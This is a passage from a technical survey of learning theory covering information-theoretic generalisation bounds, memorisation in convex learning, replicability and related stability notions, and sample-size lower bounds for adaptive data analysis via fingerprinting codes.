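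In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) constructed a convex problem in which mutual information and CMI are both too large for bounds based on them to recover the known error rate of gradient descent. They found similar limits for versions with added noise. These results left open whether some other algorithm could learn equally well while revealing less about its training data.

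Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, ruled this out for mutual information. In Livni's example, every coordinate of a record is 1/√d or −1/√d with an unknown bias, and the loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖². The best w is the population mean. Any useful estimate of a coordinate's bias must correlate with that coordinate in the sample, so it reveals a little about the records. Over d coordinates, these small amounts add up to at least

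d/(ε⁵n⁶)

nats for some distribution, up to constants and logarithms. At the optimal rate, where ε is about 1/√n, this is d/n^3.5. A finer analysis shows that the best error bound mutual information can give here is about √(d/n), which holds for every algorithm anyway. Unlike in the threshold problem, the information need not be infinite. A learner that rounds its output to a grid reveals only about d·ln n nats, but that still grows with the dimension.

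Every choice of w generalises well on this problem. After terms cancel, the generalisation error is 2w·(z̄ − μ), where z̄ is the sample average and μ the population mean. Since w has length at most 1, the error is at most 2‖z̄ − μ‖, which averages at most 2/√n in any dimension.

CMI can't exceed n bits, so it might have avoided this problem. Livni noted that a learner can train on √n of its n records, chosen at random, which limits CMI to √n bits and gives an error of about n^(−1/4). Livni then asked whether any learner could have a CMI well below √n bits and still reach the optimal error of 1/√n.

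Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that if d is at least of order n²·ln n, every learner that comes within ε of the lowest loss has a CMI of order at least 1/ε² under some distribution. Their proof uses similar records with the linear loss −w·z. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at a minimum rate and need only about 1/ε records, the lower bound is of order 1/ε. Both bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors, because a learner can discard all but the records it needs.

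For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, 400 records are enough to learn, but CMI must then be of order 400, which makes the error bound useless. With more data, the learner can still train on only 400 records. The bound then shrinks as the total number of records n grows, but it reaches 0.05 only when n is about 1/ε⁴, or 160,000.

The same lower bounds hold for a refined version of CMI, which measures the information about each coin given only its own pair. Attias and colleagues also conclude that a learner with the optimal sample size cannot compute its output from a small fixed number of records. Steinke and Zakynthinou had shown that a learner that computes its output from k records has a CMI of at most k·ln(2n), so a small k would contradict the lower bound.

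### What the learner's output gives away

Attias and colleagues also show that high CMI corresponds to memorisation of individual records. Their adversary sees the learner's output and one record, and guesses whether that record was in the training data. For every learner with the optimal sample size, there is a distribution under which the adversary identifies a constant fraction of the training records, up to logarithmic factors, while almost never mistaking a fresh record for a training record.

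A simple case shows how this works. Let n = 400 and d = 1,000,000, with all coordinates fair coin flips, and let w be the sample average scaled to length 1. For a training record, w·z is about 1/√n, or 0.05, because the record contributed to the average. For a fresh record, w·z is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.001. Now compare two queries derived from the same output:

- The loss −w·z averages −0.05 on the sample and 0 on the population, an error of 0.05.
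- The query "is w·z above 0.025?" averages 1 on the sample and practically 0 on the population, an error of nearly 1.

CMI is close to its maximum of 400 bits, so it does not explain why the learner's own loss generalises. It does correctly indicate a problem with the second query, because the output does not satisfy post hoc generalisation. An analyst can ignore the large CMI if they will only ever look at the loss, but not if they publish w for others to use.

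Whether an information measure explains a learner's generalisation is a separate question from whether it composes adaptively. Ordinary CMI gives a nearly tight generalisation bound for the threshold learner but doesn't compose adaptively. Universal CMI does compose, but it is never smaller than CMI, so it explains the generalisation of convex learners no better. Adaptive composition requires a guarantee that covers more distributions, while explaining generalisation for a particular loss requires a measure that ignores information irrelevant to that loss.

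Steinke and Zakynthinou's evaluated CMI is a measure of the latter kind. It counts only the information in the losses on the table's 2n records, so it guarantees generalisation only for that loss. It doesn't help in this example, because each loss is either 0.05 below zero or close to zero, and that difference alone shows which record of each pair was in the dataset.

### Bounds for a compressed output

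Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that the failures are not inherent to CMI. They project the learner's output onto a random space of far fewer dimensions, add noise, and bound the CMI of this compressed version, which is used only in the proof. The final bound also includes the difference between the generalisation errors of the original and compressed outputs.

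For the linear loss of Attias and colleagues, projecting onto a single dimension is enough to bound the expected generalisation error by 8LR/√n for every algorithm, distribution and original dimension, where R is the maximum length of w and L is the factor that scales the loss. The same method covers the strongly convex example and Livni's example, because the squared terms in those losses cancel when one subtracts the sample average from the population average.

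The improved bound also multiplies CMI by the average squared difference between the two losses in a pair. In the case with 400 records, that average is about 0.0025, and the bound is 0.059 even without compression, close to the true error of 0.05.

These results repair the method but don't improve the known bounds for the examples. Bounding the error directly by the distance between the sample and population means gives LR/√n, one eighth of the bound from the general formula. For a wider family of problems, with losses that need not be convex, Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain a slower rate of n^(−1/4). Their bound is also specific to one loss, because the compressed output only has to match the original's generalisation error on that loss. The bound therefore does not protect against the membership query, or against anything else an analyst might compute from the original output.

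Sefidgaran and colleagues also dispute that memorisation is necessary. For any learner on the linear problem, they construct a second algorithm whose expected generalisation error is almost the same and whose CMI is small compared with n. No adversary can reliably recognise a constant fraction of the second algorithm's training records without also mistaking fresh records for training records. But generalisation error is the gap between sample and population loss, and even an algorithm that ignores the data has an expected gap of zero. The theorem of Attias and colleagues concerns learners whose population loss is close to the lowest possible, and Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge that their second algorithm doesn't meet its conditions, so the two results are compatible. A small gap doesn't require memorisation, but in high dimensions an accurate learner with the optimal number of records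 must memorise under some distributions.

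## Closeness to a reference distribution and replicability, 2016–2026

An algorithm can't overfit its sample if it would have given much the same output on any other sample from the population D. Several notions define stability this way. They compare the algorithm's output on one dataset with its output on a fresh dataset drawn from D, or with a reference distribution that depends only on D, rather than measuring the effect of changing one record.

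Suppose two research teams each collect a million yes/no records from a population where half the answers are yes. Each sample average has a standard deviation of 0.0005, and the expected difference between the two is about 0.00056. Each team rounds its average to the nearest point of a randomly positioned grid with points 0.02 apart, which moves the average by at most 0.01.

**Replicability.** Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues proposed this notion in 2022. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every D, two runs on independent samples with the same random bits give the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. If the teams share a randomly positioned grid, their results differ only when a rounding boundary falls between their averages, which happens with probability 0.00056/0.02, or 2.8%. With a fixed grid, teams studying a population whose mean lies on a boundary would disagree about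 half the time.

Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues introduced **TV-indistinguishability** in 2023. It requires only that the output distributions on two independent samples be within TV distance ρ on average, so the runs need not share random bits. To someone who doesn't know the grid's position, the rounded average is the sample average plus uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01. The average TV distance between the two teams' output distributions is again 2.8%.

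**Perfect generalisation.** Rachel Cummings and colleagues defined this condition in 2016. For every D there must be a reference distribution such that, for all but a fraction β of samples S and for every set O of outputs,

e^(−ε)·(Pr[R ∈ O] − δ) ≤ Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε·Pr[R ∈ O] + δ,

where R comes from the reference distribution. A one-way version keeps only the right-hand inequality. For the rounded average, R can be the population mean plus the same uniform noise. All but 0.07% of sample averages lie within 0.002 of the population mean, so the condition holds with β = 0.0007, ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. Replacing the rounding with Laplace noise of scale 0.01 gives ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.

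**Typical stability.** Bassily and Freund (2016), in *Typical Stability*, extended the same comparison to datasets with dependent records. The guarantee covers a chosen family of distributions over datasets. Their basic mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale d/ε to a query's sample value, where d is chosen so that the sample value is rarely more than d from its expected value. The query can be unbounded, as long as its sample value is concentrated.

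Unlike differential privacy, these conditions ignore datasets that D would almost never produce, but they require the output to stay much the same when every record is replaced. An algorithm that publishes one of its million records, chosen at random, fails all four when the population is continuous, because two samples have no records in common. It is still TV stable between neighbouring datasets, with τ equal to one in a million, and the published record hardly affects generalisation.

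### Generalisation with high probability

For a replicable algorithm that outputs a query, generalisation takes only a few lines to prove. Let q be the output on S, and let q′ be the output on a second, independent sample with the same random bits. The query q′ is independent of S, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as to a query fixed in advance. Since q and q′ are the same with probability at least 1 − ρ,

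Pr[|q(S) − q(D)| > α] ≤ 2e^(−2nα²) + ρ.

TV-indistinguishability gives the same bound. For perfect generalisation, the comparison is with a query drawn from the reference distribution, and the right side of the bound becomes 2e^ε·e^(−2nα²) + δ + β. Bassily and Freund prove a similar result for concentrated queries on dependent records.

The parameter ε affects only the probability of a large error, not its size, so even ε = 1 is harmless here. With Laplace noise of scale 0.01 on the average of a million records, a query computed from the answer has an error above 0.005 with probability at most 0.07%, and β accounts for nearly all of that bound. The proof doesn't require accurate answers on the sample or many copies of the interaction.

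However, the noise has to be larger, because it must hide the sampling error of the whole dataset, which is of order 1/√n, and not just the effect of one record, which is at most 1/n. The same noisy average is differentially private with ε = 0.0001, which is 2,000 times smaller than its ε for perfect generalisation.

### Which versions are equivalent

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) classifies notions of this kind by how they measure closeness and by whether the reference distribution may depend on D. Its results concern classes of yes/no classifiers. A learner for a class receives records labelled by some classifier in the class and must, with high probability, output a classifier with low population error. Two notions are weakly equivalent if every class with a learner satisfying either notion also has a learner, possibly a different algorithm, satisfying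 the other.

| Reference distribution | Weakly equivalent notions | Possible records |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every D | Pure differential privacy; closeness in KL or Rényi divergence; one-way perfect generalisation with δ = 0 | Any set |
| May depend on D | Differential privacy with δ > 0; closeness in KL divergence; low mutual information; global stability | Any set |
| May depend on D | All those in the previous row; closeness in TV distance; replicability | Countable set |
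| May depend on D | All those in the previous row; one-way perfect generalisation; max-information | Finite set |

Rényi divergences range from KL divergence to the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. Global stability requires one particular output to appear with at least some fixed probability. Moran and colleagues use "KL-stability" and "TV-stability" to mean closeness to a reference distribution, not KL or TV stability between neighbouring datasets.

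The first row requires a single reference distribution that works for every D, while the other rows allow a different one for each D. The KL divergence and the mutual information may grow with n, as long as they do so more slowly than n, but the TV distance must shrink to zero.

The proof for the first row shows why the equivalence does not hold algorithm by algorithm. If a class has a purely private learner, there is a distribution P over classifiers such that a draw from P fits any correctly labelled sample of n examples with a probability that falls at most polynomially in n. A new learner draws classifiers from P until one fits its sample. Its output distribution is P restricted to the classifiers that fit, so its KL divergence from P is at most of order ln n. For thresholds with 1,000 possible cut-offs and a uniform P, the divergence is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. But this learner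 isn't differentially private for any finite ε when δ = 0, because changing one label can make a possible output impossible.

No learner for thresholds on the real line meets any condition in the first two rows, but one can have conditional mutual information below two bits. Bounded conditional mutual information is therefore not equivalent to those conditions.

Moran and colleagues deliberately leave out running time, and the equivalences don't account for sample size either. Some of the proofs rely on the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that predicts labels one at a time. The resulting learner may need a number of records given by a tower of exponentials whose height is the original sample size. A tower of five twos equals 2^65,536. The equivalences also don't preserve composition, since for finite sets of records, max-information on independent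 draws is weakly equivalent to replicability, but only replicability composes adaptively.

### What each conversion costs

*Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit conversions and the number of records each one uses. Its results cover any task with a set of acceptable outputs for each D, including estimation and hypothesis testing. The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors, and n is the sample size of the original algorithm.

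| From | To | Records needed | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicability with ρ = 0.01 | (ε, δ)-differential privacy | n·ln(1/δ)/ε | None |
| Differential privacy with small δ | One-way perfect generalisation | About n² | None |
| One-way perfect generalisation | Replicability | n | Finite set of outputs; can be very slow |
| Replicability with ρ = 0.01 | Perfect generalisation with parameter ε | n/ε² | None |

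To make a replicable algorithm private, one splits a larger dataset into parts and runs the algorithm on each part with the same random bits. Most runs then give the same output, which a private selection method can find because changing one record affects only one run. The full conversion repeats this with several sets of random bits, in case the runs for one set don't agree.

The square in the second row comes from the need to keep max-information small. The max-information of a private algorithm on m independent records is of order ε²m, so ε must be about 1/√m. Running an algorithm with a constant ε on a random n of the m records reduces its ε to about n/m, which reaches 1/√m when m is about n². Ignoring constants, an algorithm for 1,000 records therefore needs about a million records.

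Perfect generalisation makes output distributions similar, but replicability requires identical outputs. Correlated sampling uses shared randomness to make similar distributions likely to produce the same output. The two teams share a long random list of pairs, each with a possible output and a number between 0 and 1. Each team takes the first output whose number is below the probability that its own algorithm gives to that output, so its choice follows its own algorithm's distribution. If the two distributions are within TV distance η, the teams choose the same output with probability at least (1 − η)/(1 + η), or 94.5% for η = 0.028.

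The search takes about as many steps as there are possible outputs, or about 10^34 for twenty answers that each lie on a grid of 50 points. Bun and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is no efficient general way to convert private algorithms into replicable ones. In their example, every record is an encryption of the same unknown bit under one public key, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. A private algorithm can pick a random record and re-encrypt it without learning the bit. An efficient replicable algorithm would almost always output one particular ciphertext for 0 and another for 1. An attacker could find both ciphertexts by running the algorithm on encryptions of known bits, then use them to decrypt an unknown ciphertext.

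The sample sizes are also close to the smallest possible. Estimating the biases of d independent coins to constant accuracy takes about ln d records without any stability requirement. Differential privacy raises this to about √d, and perfect generalisation or replicability raises it to about d. For 10,000 coins, ignoring constants and logarithms, differential privacy therefore takes 100 records and the other two take 10,000.

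### Adaptive composition with an independent transcript

Bassily and Freund (2016) stated that typically stable algorithms compose adaptively, with ε growing roughly as √k for k algorithms. The result is surprising because the stability guarantee may cover only independent records, and max-information on product distributions fails to compose for that reason. Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Composition*, found a gap in the original proof, repaired it and extended the theorem to algorithms with different parameters.

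Suppose two algorithms run in sequence on the same dataset, and the second also receives the first's output, y₁. For each fixed y₁, the second algorithm is close to its reference distribution on all but a fraction β₂ of datasets. Call a dataset and a first output a bad pair if the second algorithm is not close for them. The actual first output depends on the data, so it may form a bad pair with its dataset much more often than a fixed output would.

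The proof first replaces the real output with one drawn from the first algorithm's reference distribution. This reference output is independent of the data, so it forms a bad pair with probability at most β₂. The first algorithm is close to its reference distribution, so switching back to the real output multiplies this probability by at most e^(ε₁), apart from small additive terms. The real pair is therefore bad with probability at most about e^(ε₁)·β₂, even though the records may be dependent given y₁.

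This argument fails for the earlier example of the hash and the publisher. Each dataset has a single 20-bit hash, while the reference distribution for uniform records gives every string a probability of 2^(−20). If β and δ are zero, the hash algorithm therefore satisfies even the one-way condition only if ε₁ is at least 20·ln 2, about 13.9. For a fixed string, the publisher prints the dataset for a fraction β₂ = 2^(−20) of datasets. The product e^(ε₁)·β₂ is then at least 1, so the argument gives no protection.

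For k algorithms, the proof builds a reference transcript by drawing each output from the reference distribution determined by the earlier reference outputs, so the transcript is independent of the data. The 2016 proof instead used the real outputs to choose each reference distribution. This made the reference transcript depend on the data, although several steps treated it as independent. The remaining steps are valid once the earlier reference outputs determine each distribution.

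As long as no bad pair has occurred, the logarithm of the ratio between the real and reference probabilities of each output is usually at most 2ε in absolute value, and its average is of order ε². The fluctuations partly cancel over k rounds, as in differential privacy, so the total is of order ε·√(k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε², where δ′ is a small failure probability that the analyst chooses.

For 10,000 algorithms with ε = 0.0001, δ = 0 and β = δ′ = 10^(−10), the explicit bound gives a total ε of 0.41, compared with 1 from adding the separate values of ε. But the total β and δ are both about 0.02, so the bound is useful only if each algorithm starts with an extremely small β.

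Under typical stability, square-root growth in ε doesn't reduce the number of records needed as it usually does. An average with noise of size σ has an ε of about 1/(σ√n), because the noise has to hide the full sampling error. For k answers the total is about √k/(σ√n), so n must be of order k/σ². That is the same rate as for raw averages or splitting, whereas differential privacy needs only about √k/σ². Typical stability is more useful for dependent records, where splitting may not work because the parts can depend on one another. Even there, mechanisms that add fixed noise are subject to Rapoport and colleagues' limit of about n adaptive questions.

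For TV-indistinguishability, the only known bound is linear, kρ. It can't be improved much in general, because the earlier example of publishing the whole dataset with probability 0.01 works the same way for two independent samples of continuous data.

### Combining replicable algorithms

Replicable algorithms also compose adaptively. The probability that at least one of k results differs is at most kρ, and it does grow with k. Suppose the two teams measure 100 independent yes/no features and round each average on its own shared grid. Each feature gives different results with probability 2.8%, so at least one differs with probability 94%. To bring that back to 2.8%, each feature must differ only about 0.028% of the time. This requires sampling errors 100 times smaller, which takes 10,000 times as many records.

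In general, solving k problems this way takes about nk² records if each problem needs n. Bun and colleagues pointed out that, for problems fixed in advance, converting to differential privacy and back takes about n²k records instead, and asked whether nk was possible.

Banihashem and colleagues achieve a sample size of nk, up to logarithmic factors, when the problems are fixed in advance. They convert each replicable algorithm into a perfectly generalising one with an ε of about ρ/√k, which takes about nk/ρ² records, and run all k algorithms on the same records. By the composition theorem, the list of outputs has an ε of about ρ, and correlated sampling on that list makes it replicable. If each original algorithm gives a wrong answer with probability β₀, the bound on the combined algorithm's failure probability is about k√β₀, so the original algorithms must be very reliable. The coin problem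 shows that no general method can do better than linear in n or k.

Sampling all the answers together reduces the number of records needed. Suppose the teams have 100 million records each and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to all 100 averages. Before the noise is added, their two lists of averages are about 0.0007 apart in Euclidean distance, so the TV distance between their output distributions is about 0.028. After rounding the answers to a finite set, correlated sampling gives both teams the same list with probability at least 94.5%. With separate grids and the same number of records, at least one result would differ about 25% of the time.

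Correlated sampling needs the complete list of problems before it can produce any output. An adaptive analyst chooses the second problem only after seeing the first answer, so the method doesn't apply, even though the perfectly generalising algorithms compose adaptively. Banihashem and colleagues use a game with k rounds to prove that adaptivity makes the larger sample size unavoidable. In each round the algorithm receives fresh flips of a new coin and must say whether heads or tails is more likely. The coin's bias is 1/2 − τ or 1/2 + τ with probability 1/3 each, and otherwise a random value in between, for which either answer counts as correct. A single round takes n flips, where n is about 1/τ².

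Suppose the algorithm uses m flips in a round and its random bits are fixed. If it is usually right, its probability of answering "heads" must rise from below 3/16 at one extreme bias to above 13/16 at the other. This probability can't change faster than about √m per unit of bias, so both answers have probability at least 1/3 across a range of biases with width of order 1/√m. A random bias falls in that range with probability of order 1/(τ√m). When it does, two runs disagree with probability at least 4/9.

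The coins are independent, so these disagreements accumulate over the rounds. Keeping the total chance of disagreement small requires k/(τ√m) to be at most a constant, so m must be at least of order k²/τ², or nk². With τ = 0.1 and 100 rounds, that is about a million flips per round, ignoring constants. If the same 100 coins were fixed in advance, about 10,000 flips of each would be enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

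The single-round argument in the proof compares two runs with the same history. It doesn't apply directly to two runs that have only given the same answers so far, because their past flips differ and may influence their next answers. Banihashem and colleagues therefore add a third, "phantom" run that has the second run's history but fresh flips in the current round. The second and third runs give different answers with at least the single-round probability, and whenever they do, at least one of them also differs from the first. Both are equally likely to differ from the first, so the probability that the first and second runs disagree is at least half the single-round probability.

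Every round of this game uses new data, possibly from a new distribution, so the lower bound does not show how many records are needed to answer adaptive questions about one reused dataset. The extra records are needed to get identical answers on a second run, not to prevent overfitting.

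## How many adaptive questions a weaker notion can support, 2014–2026

When the allowed error α is a fixed constant, differentially private mechanisms can answer about n² adaptive queries from n records. A weaker notion can improve on this only if some mechanism, private or not, can answer more.

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, gave the first general limit. They proved that if one-way functions exist, no computationally efficient mechanism can accurately answer n^(3+o(1)) adaptive queries. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography assumes they exist. A mechanism is efficient if it answers each query in time polynomial in n and in d, the number of bits in a record.

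Their analyst recovers the dataset one record at a time, using about n² queries for each. The method comes from watermarking, where a film distributor gives every customer a copy with different hidden marks. Pirates may mix their copies, but wherever all their copies carry the same mark, the mixture must carry it too. A fingerprinting code chooses the marks so that any such mixture identifies at least one pirate. In the attack, the possible records are the customers, each query gives every record a mark of 0 or 1, and the mechanism's answers are the pirated copy. Accurate answers must reflect the marks of the records in the sample, so they eventually identify one of those records. The analyst excludes that record from later queries and repeats the process until too few records remain for the mechanism to answer accurately.

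Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, reduced the number of queries to order n². An ordinary fingerprinting code can identify only one pirate, because the group can hand over one member's copy. In an interactive code, the distributor releases a series in episodes and cuts off each pirate once identified, so the others must use their own copies. About n² marks are enough to find the whole group. Differentially private mechanisms come close to the n² limit on queries, so Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient mechanism "may as well be differentially private".

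Both results depend on the dimension d. If n is much larger than 2^d, the sample resembles the population so closely that every query is safe. For larger d, a mechanism that maintains a model of the whole population can answer about 2^(n/√d) queries, but it takes time exponential in d. The limit on efficient mechanisms therefore applies when 2^d grows faster than any power of n. Steinke and Ullman's limit on mechanisms with unlimited computing time requires d to be of order n². Some real data have that many dimensions. Hardt and Ullman mention genetic studies with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome, and for 500 patients, n² is 250,000.

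### Scoring the possible records

These attacks establish the dependence on k for constant α. Nissim and colleagues added the dependence on α, for mechanisms that satisfy post hoc generalisation. Their attack is easiest to follow for a mechanism that sees only a query's values on its own n records. The population is uniform over 8n/α possible values, and the analyst keeps a score for each value, starting at zero. In every round, the analyst

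1. draws a number p between 0 and 1, and builds a query q that gives each value a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise;
2. receives the answer a, and adds (a − p)·(q(x) − p) to the score of every value x, after limiting a − p to at most 10α in either direction;
3. accuses every value whose score is close to a cap τ or to −τ, where τ is of order α·√(k·ln(1/α)), and sets all later queries to 0 on the accused values, whose scores then stay fixed.

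After k rounds, the analyst asks a final query that equals each value's score divided by τ. It lies between −1 and 1.

For a value x outside the sample, q(x) does not affect the answer, so the score is a random walk with mean zero and typically ends at a distance of order α√k from zero.

Scores in the sample drift upwards. Let g(p) be the mechanism's average answer when the bias is p. Differentiating g shows that the sample's total score rises by p(1 − p)·g′(p) on average. Averaging over p and integrating by parts gives ∫(2p − 1)·g(p) dp, which is 1/6 when g(p) = p. Noise with mean zero does not change g, so it widens the random walks without slowing the drift. Nissim and colleagues use a more general inequality, with 1/12 in place of 1/6, that allows for inaccurate answers.

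Accusations stop the mechanism from relying on a few records. If it answered from a small subsample, those records would have nearly all of the score, and a query with bounded values could not turn a few huge scores into a large average. Once the analyst accuses these records, their values no longer carry information about p. If the analyst has accused more than a fraction 6α of the sample, ordinary queries already overfit. The accused records lower the sample average but hardly affect the population mean, because they are a tiny part of the population. The average and the mean then differ by at least 3α in any round with p above 3/4.

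If accuracy and generalisation both hold to the end, the sample's scores sum to at least k/18. The final query's sample average is then of order k/(nτ), which is √k/(nα) ignoring the logarithmic factor, while its population mean is close to zero. The two differ by more than α when n is below about √k/α².

For example, suppose a mechanism has 20,000 records and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05. After a million queries, the average score in the sample is about 8, and scores outside it have a standard deviation of about 20. If the final query caps scores at three standard deviations and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, its generalisation error is about 0.07. The analyst still can't tell whether any particular value is in the sample, because a shift of 0.4 standard deviations is far too small to detect from one score and shows up only in the average over 20,000 records.

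### From restricted mechanisms to all mechanisms

A general mechanism can read the whole query, including its values outside the sample, so it could estimate p directly. The analyst prevents this with random masks, an idea Hardt and Ullman had used in the form of encryption. Every possible data value gets its own secret string of k random bits, which is part of the record. In round j, the analyst flips the intended 0 or 1 for each data value if the jth bit of its string is 1. The mechanism can undo this for the records it holds, because it has their strings, but the rest of the query looks like random noise.

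With this change, Nissim and colleagues' theorem covers every mechanism. If a mechanism answers k queries to within α, and the queries also generalise to within α, both with 99% probability, then n must be at least of order

√k/(α²·√ln(1/α)).

Answering with averages plus Gaussian noise matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The masks make each record at least k bits long. Against efficient mechanisms, a pseudorandom generator can produce the masks from much shorter strings.

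KL stability, ALKL stability, MI stability, universal CMI and TV stability each limit the average error of any query that an analyst derives from the answers. If the average absolute error is at most α/100, Markov's inequality gives post hoc generalisation with 99% probability, so the theorem applies. For arbitrary queries, replacing differential privacy with any of these notions can therefore improve constants and logarithms, but not the rate √k/α².

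Weaker notions can still show that more mechanisms reach this rate, as the KL analysis did for random subsampling, and can give better rates for easier queries. The queries in the attack have an average variance of 1/6, so the theorem does not contradict the smaller sample sizes for low-variance queries.

### Accurate answers without post hoc generalisation

The theorem assumes more than accuracy on the population. A mechanism might answer close to the population mean even when its sample average is misleading. For mechanisms that only have to be accurate on the population, the fingerprinting attacks give a lower bound of √k/α, which is α times the theorem's bound.

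In the numerical example, the final query's sample average is wrong by more than 0.05 after a million queries, but the analyst can't yet recognise sample records. Without accusations, that would take about 100 million queries, when the average score in the sample would be four standard deviations above zero. The difference arises because, between a million and about 100 million queries, the analyst can find a query that overfits but not one that hides the truth from the mechanism.

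Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, tried to close this gap by raising the lower bound. They called proving the √k/α² bound for population accuracy alone an important open question. Their attack on mechanisms with only this kind of accuracy still gives only √k/α, up to a logarithm, but it sends queries in batches of about 1/α² and so needs only about α²k rounds. With 10,000 queries and α = 0.05, that is 25 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

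Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, closed the gap from above. They proved, with a proof checked in the Lean language, that a randomised mechanism can answer k adaptive queries with

√k/α + 1/α²

records, up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the cost of answering even one query. For 10,000 queries at α = 0.05, the formula gives 2,400 records, compared with 40,000 from √k/α². The logarithmic factors are large enough that these figures only show how the two rates scale.

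The older rate of √k/α² comes from keeping the total privacy parameter ε near α, so that sample averages stay within α of population means. A constant ε would give √k/α, but would allow sample averages to differ from population means by much more than α.

Nissim and colleagues' theorem implies that the new mechanism can't satisfy post hoc generalisation at accuracy α when it uses far fewer than √k/α² records, so its full set of answers can't meet any stability notion strong enough to imply post hoc generalisation. An analyst can rely on the answers, but not on the original sample's average for a query chosen after seeing them. This matters in cases such as when a research group releases the raw data after others have studied the answers.

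The same distinction appears when the mechanism knows a finite set of U possible records and the analyst asks very many queries. Lyu and Talwar proved a lower bound of √(ln U)·ln k/α³, up to a factor of ln(1/α), for mechanisms that must be close to both sample averages and population means. This matches what differential privacy achieves. For population means alone, their bound is smaller by a factor of α. They left open whether the larger bound also holds in that case, and Gribelyuk and colleagues showed that it does not by giving a mechanism for finite domains.

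| Possible records | Close to population means only | Also close to sample averages |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | √k/α + 1/α² | √k/α² |
| Known set of U values, very many queries | √(ln U)/α² | √(ln U)/α³ |

Up to logarithmic factors, including those in k, all four entries are now both necessary and sufficient. For 100-bit records, a billion queries and α = 0.05, Lyu and Talwar's two formulas give about 69,000 and 1.4 million records, ignoring constants and factors of ln(1/α). Lyu and Talwar's attack on population accuracy succeeds with constant probability, whereas the attack behind the larger lower bound succeeds with probability of order α. *Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction* (2026) notes that the theorem does not specify this constant. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a mechanism that only has to succeed with probability 2/3.

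To prove these bounds, Lyu and Talwar had to stop a mechanism from answering a large batch of queries by relying on only a few records. Their analyst hides every record behind a random mask and reveals the masks one bit per round. When a record's score becomes too high, the analyst stops revealing its mask, and the mechanism can no longer use the rest of that record. The mechanism must then rely on records across the whole sample, so the final query overfits on average.

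### Fewer rounds and narrower settings

An analyst who needs few rounds of adaptation does not need a new stability notion to avoid a sample size that grows with √k. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* defines the number of rounds as the length of the longest chain of queries in which each depends on the one before. For r rounds, it cites a mechanism with error of order r·√(ln k)/√n, compared with k^(1/4)/√n for Gaussian noise. If the analyst knows where each round ends, splitting the data into r parts takes about r·ln(k)/α² records. With 10,000 queries in five rounds and α = 0.05, this is about 18,000 records, compared with 40,000 for √k/α², ignoring constants.

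Experiments in the same paper show both cases. One two-round analysis measures how 400 attributes correlate with a label, then asks a single query based on all the results. Splitting the data gave the lowest error here. In another analysis, each of 400 queries depended on the earlier answers, and Gaussian noise reduced the error. The paper's tool, AdaptFun, computes an upper bound on the number of rounds in an analyst's program before the program runs. It builds a graph of which queries can influence which others, estimates how often each step in a loop can run, and searches for the longest chain. The bound can guide the choice of mechanism, but only if the analysis is written as a program in advance.

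Restricting the population can help even more. In *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, Huh (2026) assumes that the mechanism can sample from a known reference distribution, and that no record is more than 1/λ times as likely under the population distribution D as under the reference. With λ = 1/2, this covers a common case in machine learning, where the distribution of the features is known and only the rule that assigns yes/no labels is unknown.

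Huh's mechanism keeps a rough model of the data and updates it only when the model answers a query badly. It needs at most about 1/(λα²) updates, however many queries the analyst asks. A short log of these updates determines the whole interaction, so the proof can use a union bound over possible logs instead of a stability argument. The mechanism runs in polynomial time and needs about ln(k/α)/(λα⁴) data records, plus a term for the failure probability. Because of the factor α⁴, it needs fewer records than the √k/α² rate only for very long interactions, beyond roughly 300 million queries at α = 0.05 and λ = 1/2, ignoring constants.

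Limiting what the analyst knows has helped less. In the attacks above, the analyst chooses the population and knows every secret mask in it. In a more realistic model from 2023, described by Cohen and colleagues, one party chooses the population and another, without access to its secrets, asks the queries. Answering many more than n² queries is still hard in that model.

### Whether a weaker notion could do without randomness

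If a deterministic mechanism answers differently on two neighbouring datasets, its output distributions on that pair have TV distance 1 and infinite KL divergence. Mutual information and post hoc generalisation do allow deterministic mechanisms and so might justify answers without noise, but Cohen and colleagues' result limits this to about n queries against an analyst with unlimited computing power.

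Their attack is simplest for mechanisms that receive only a query's values on the records in their dataset. The analyst lists the possible values in order and considers queries that equal 1 on the first j values and 0 on the rest. As j rises from zero to the full list, an accurate answer must rise from about 0 to about 1. Raising j by one can change the answer only for datasets that contain the newly included value. At some j, therefore, sizeable shares of the possible datasets would produce answers on each side of 0.5. The analyst can calculate these answers in advance because the mechanism is deterministic. Asking that query rules out at least a tenth of the remaining datasets, whatever the answer. The full proof also sets aside values that appear in most of the remaining datasets.

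With 1,000 records, each with one of 20,000 possible values, there are 20,000^1,000 possible datasets, and about 94,000 such queries are enough to identify the true one or force an error above 0.1. The attack must be designed for the mechanism. A single analyst who defeated every deterministic mechanism with so few queries would also defeat randomised ones, because a randomised mechanism is a random choice among deterministic ones.

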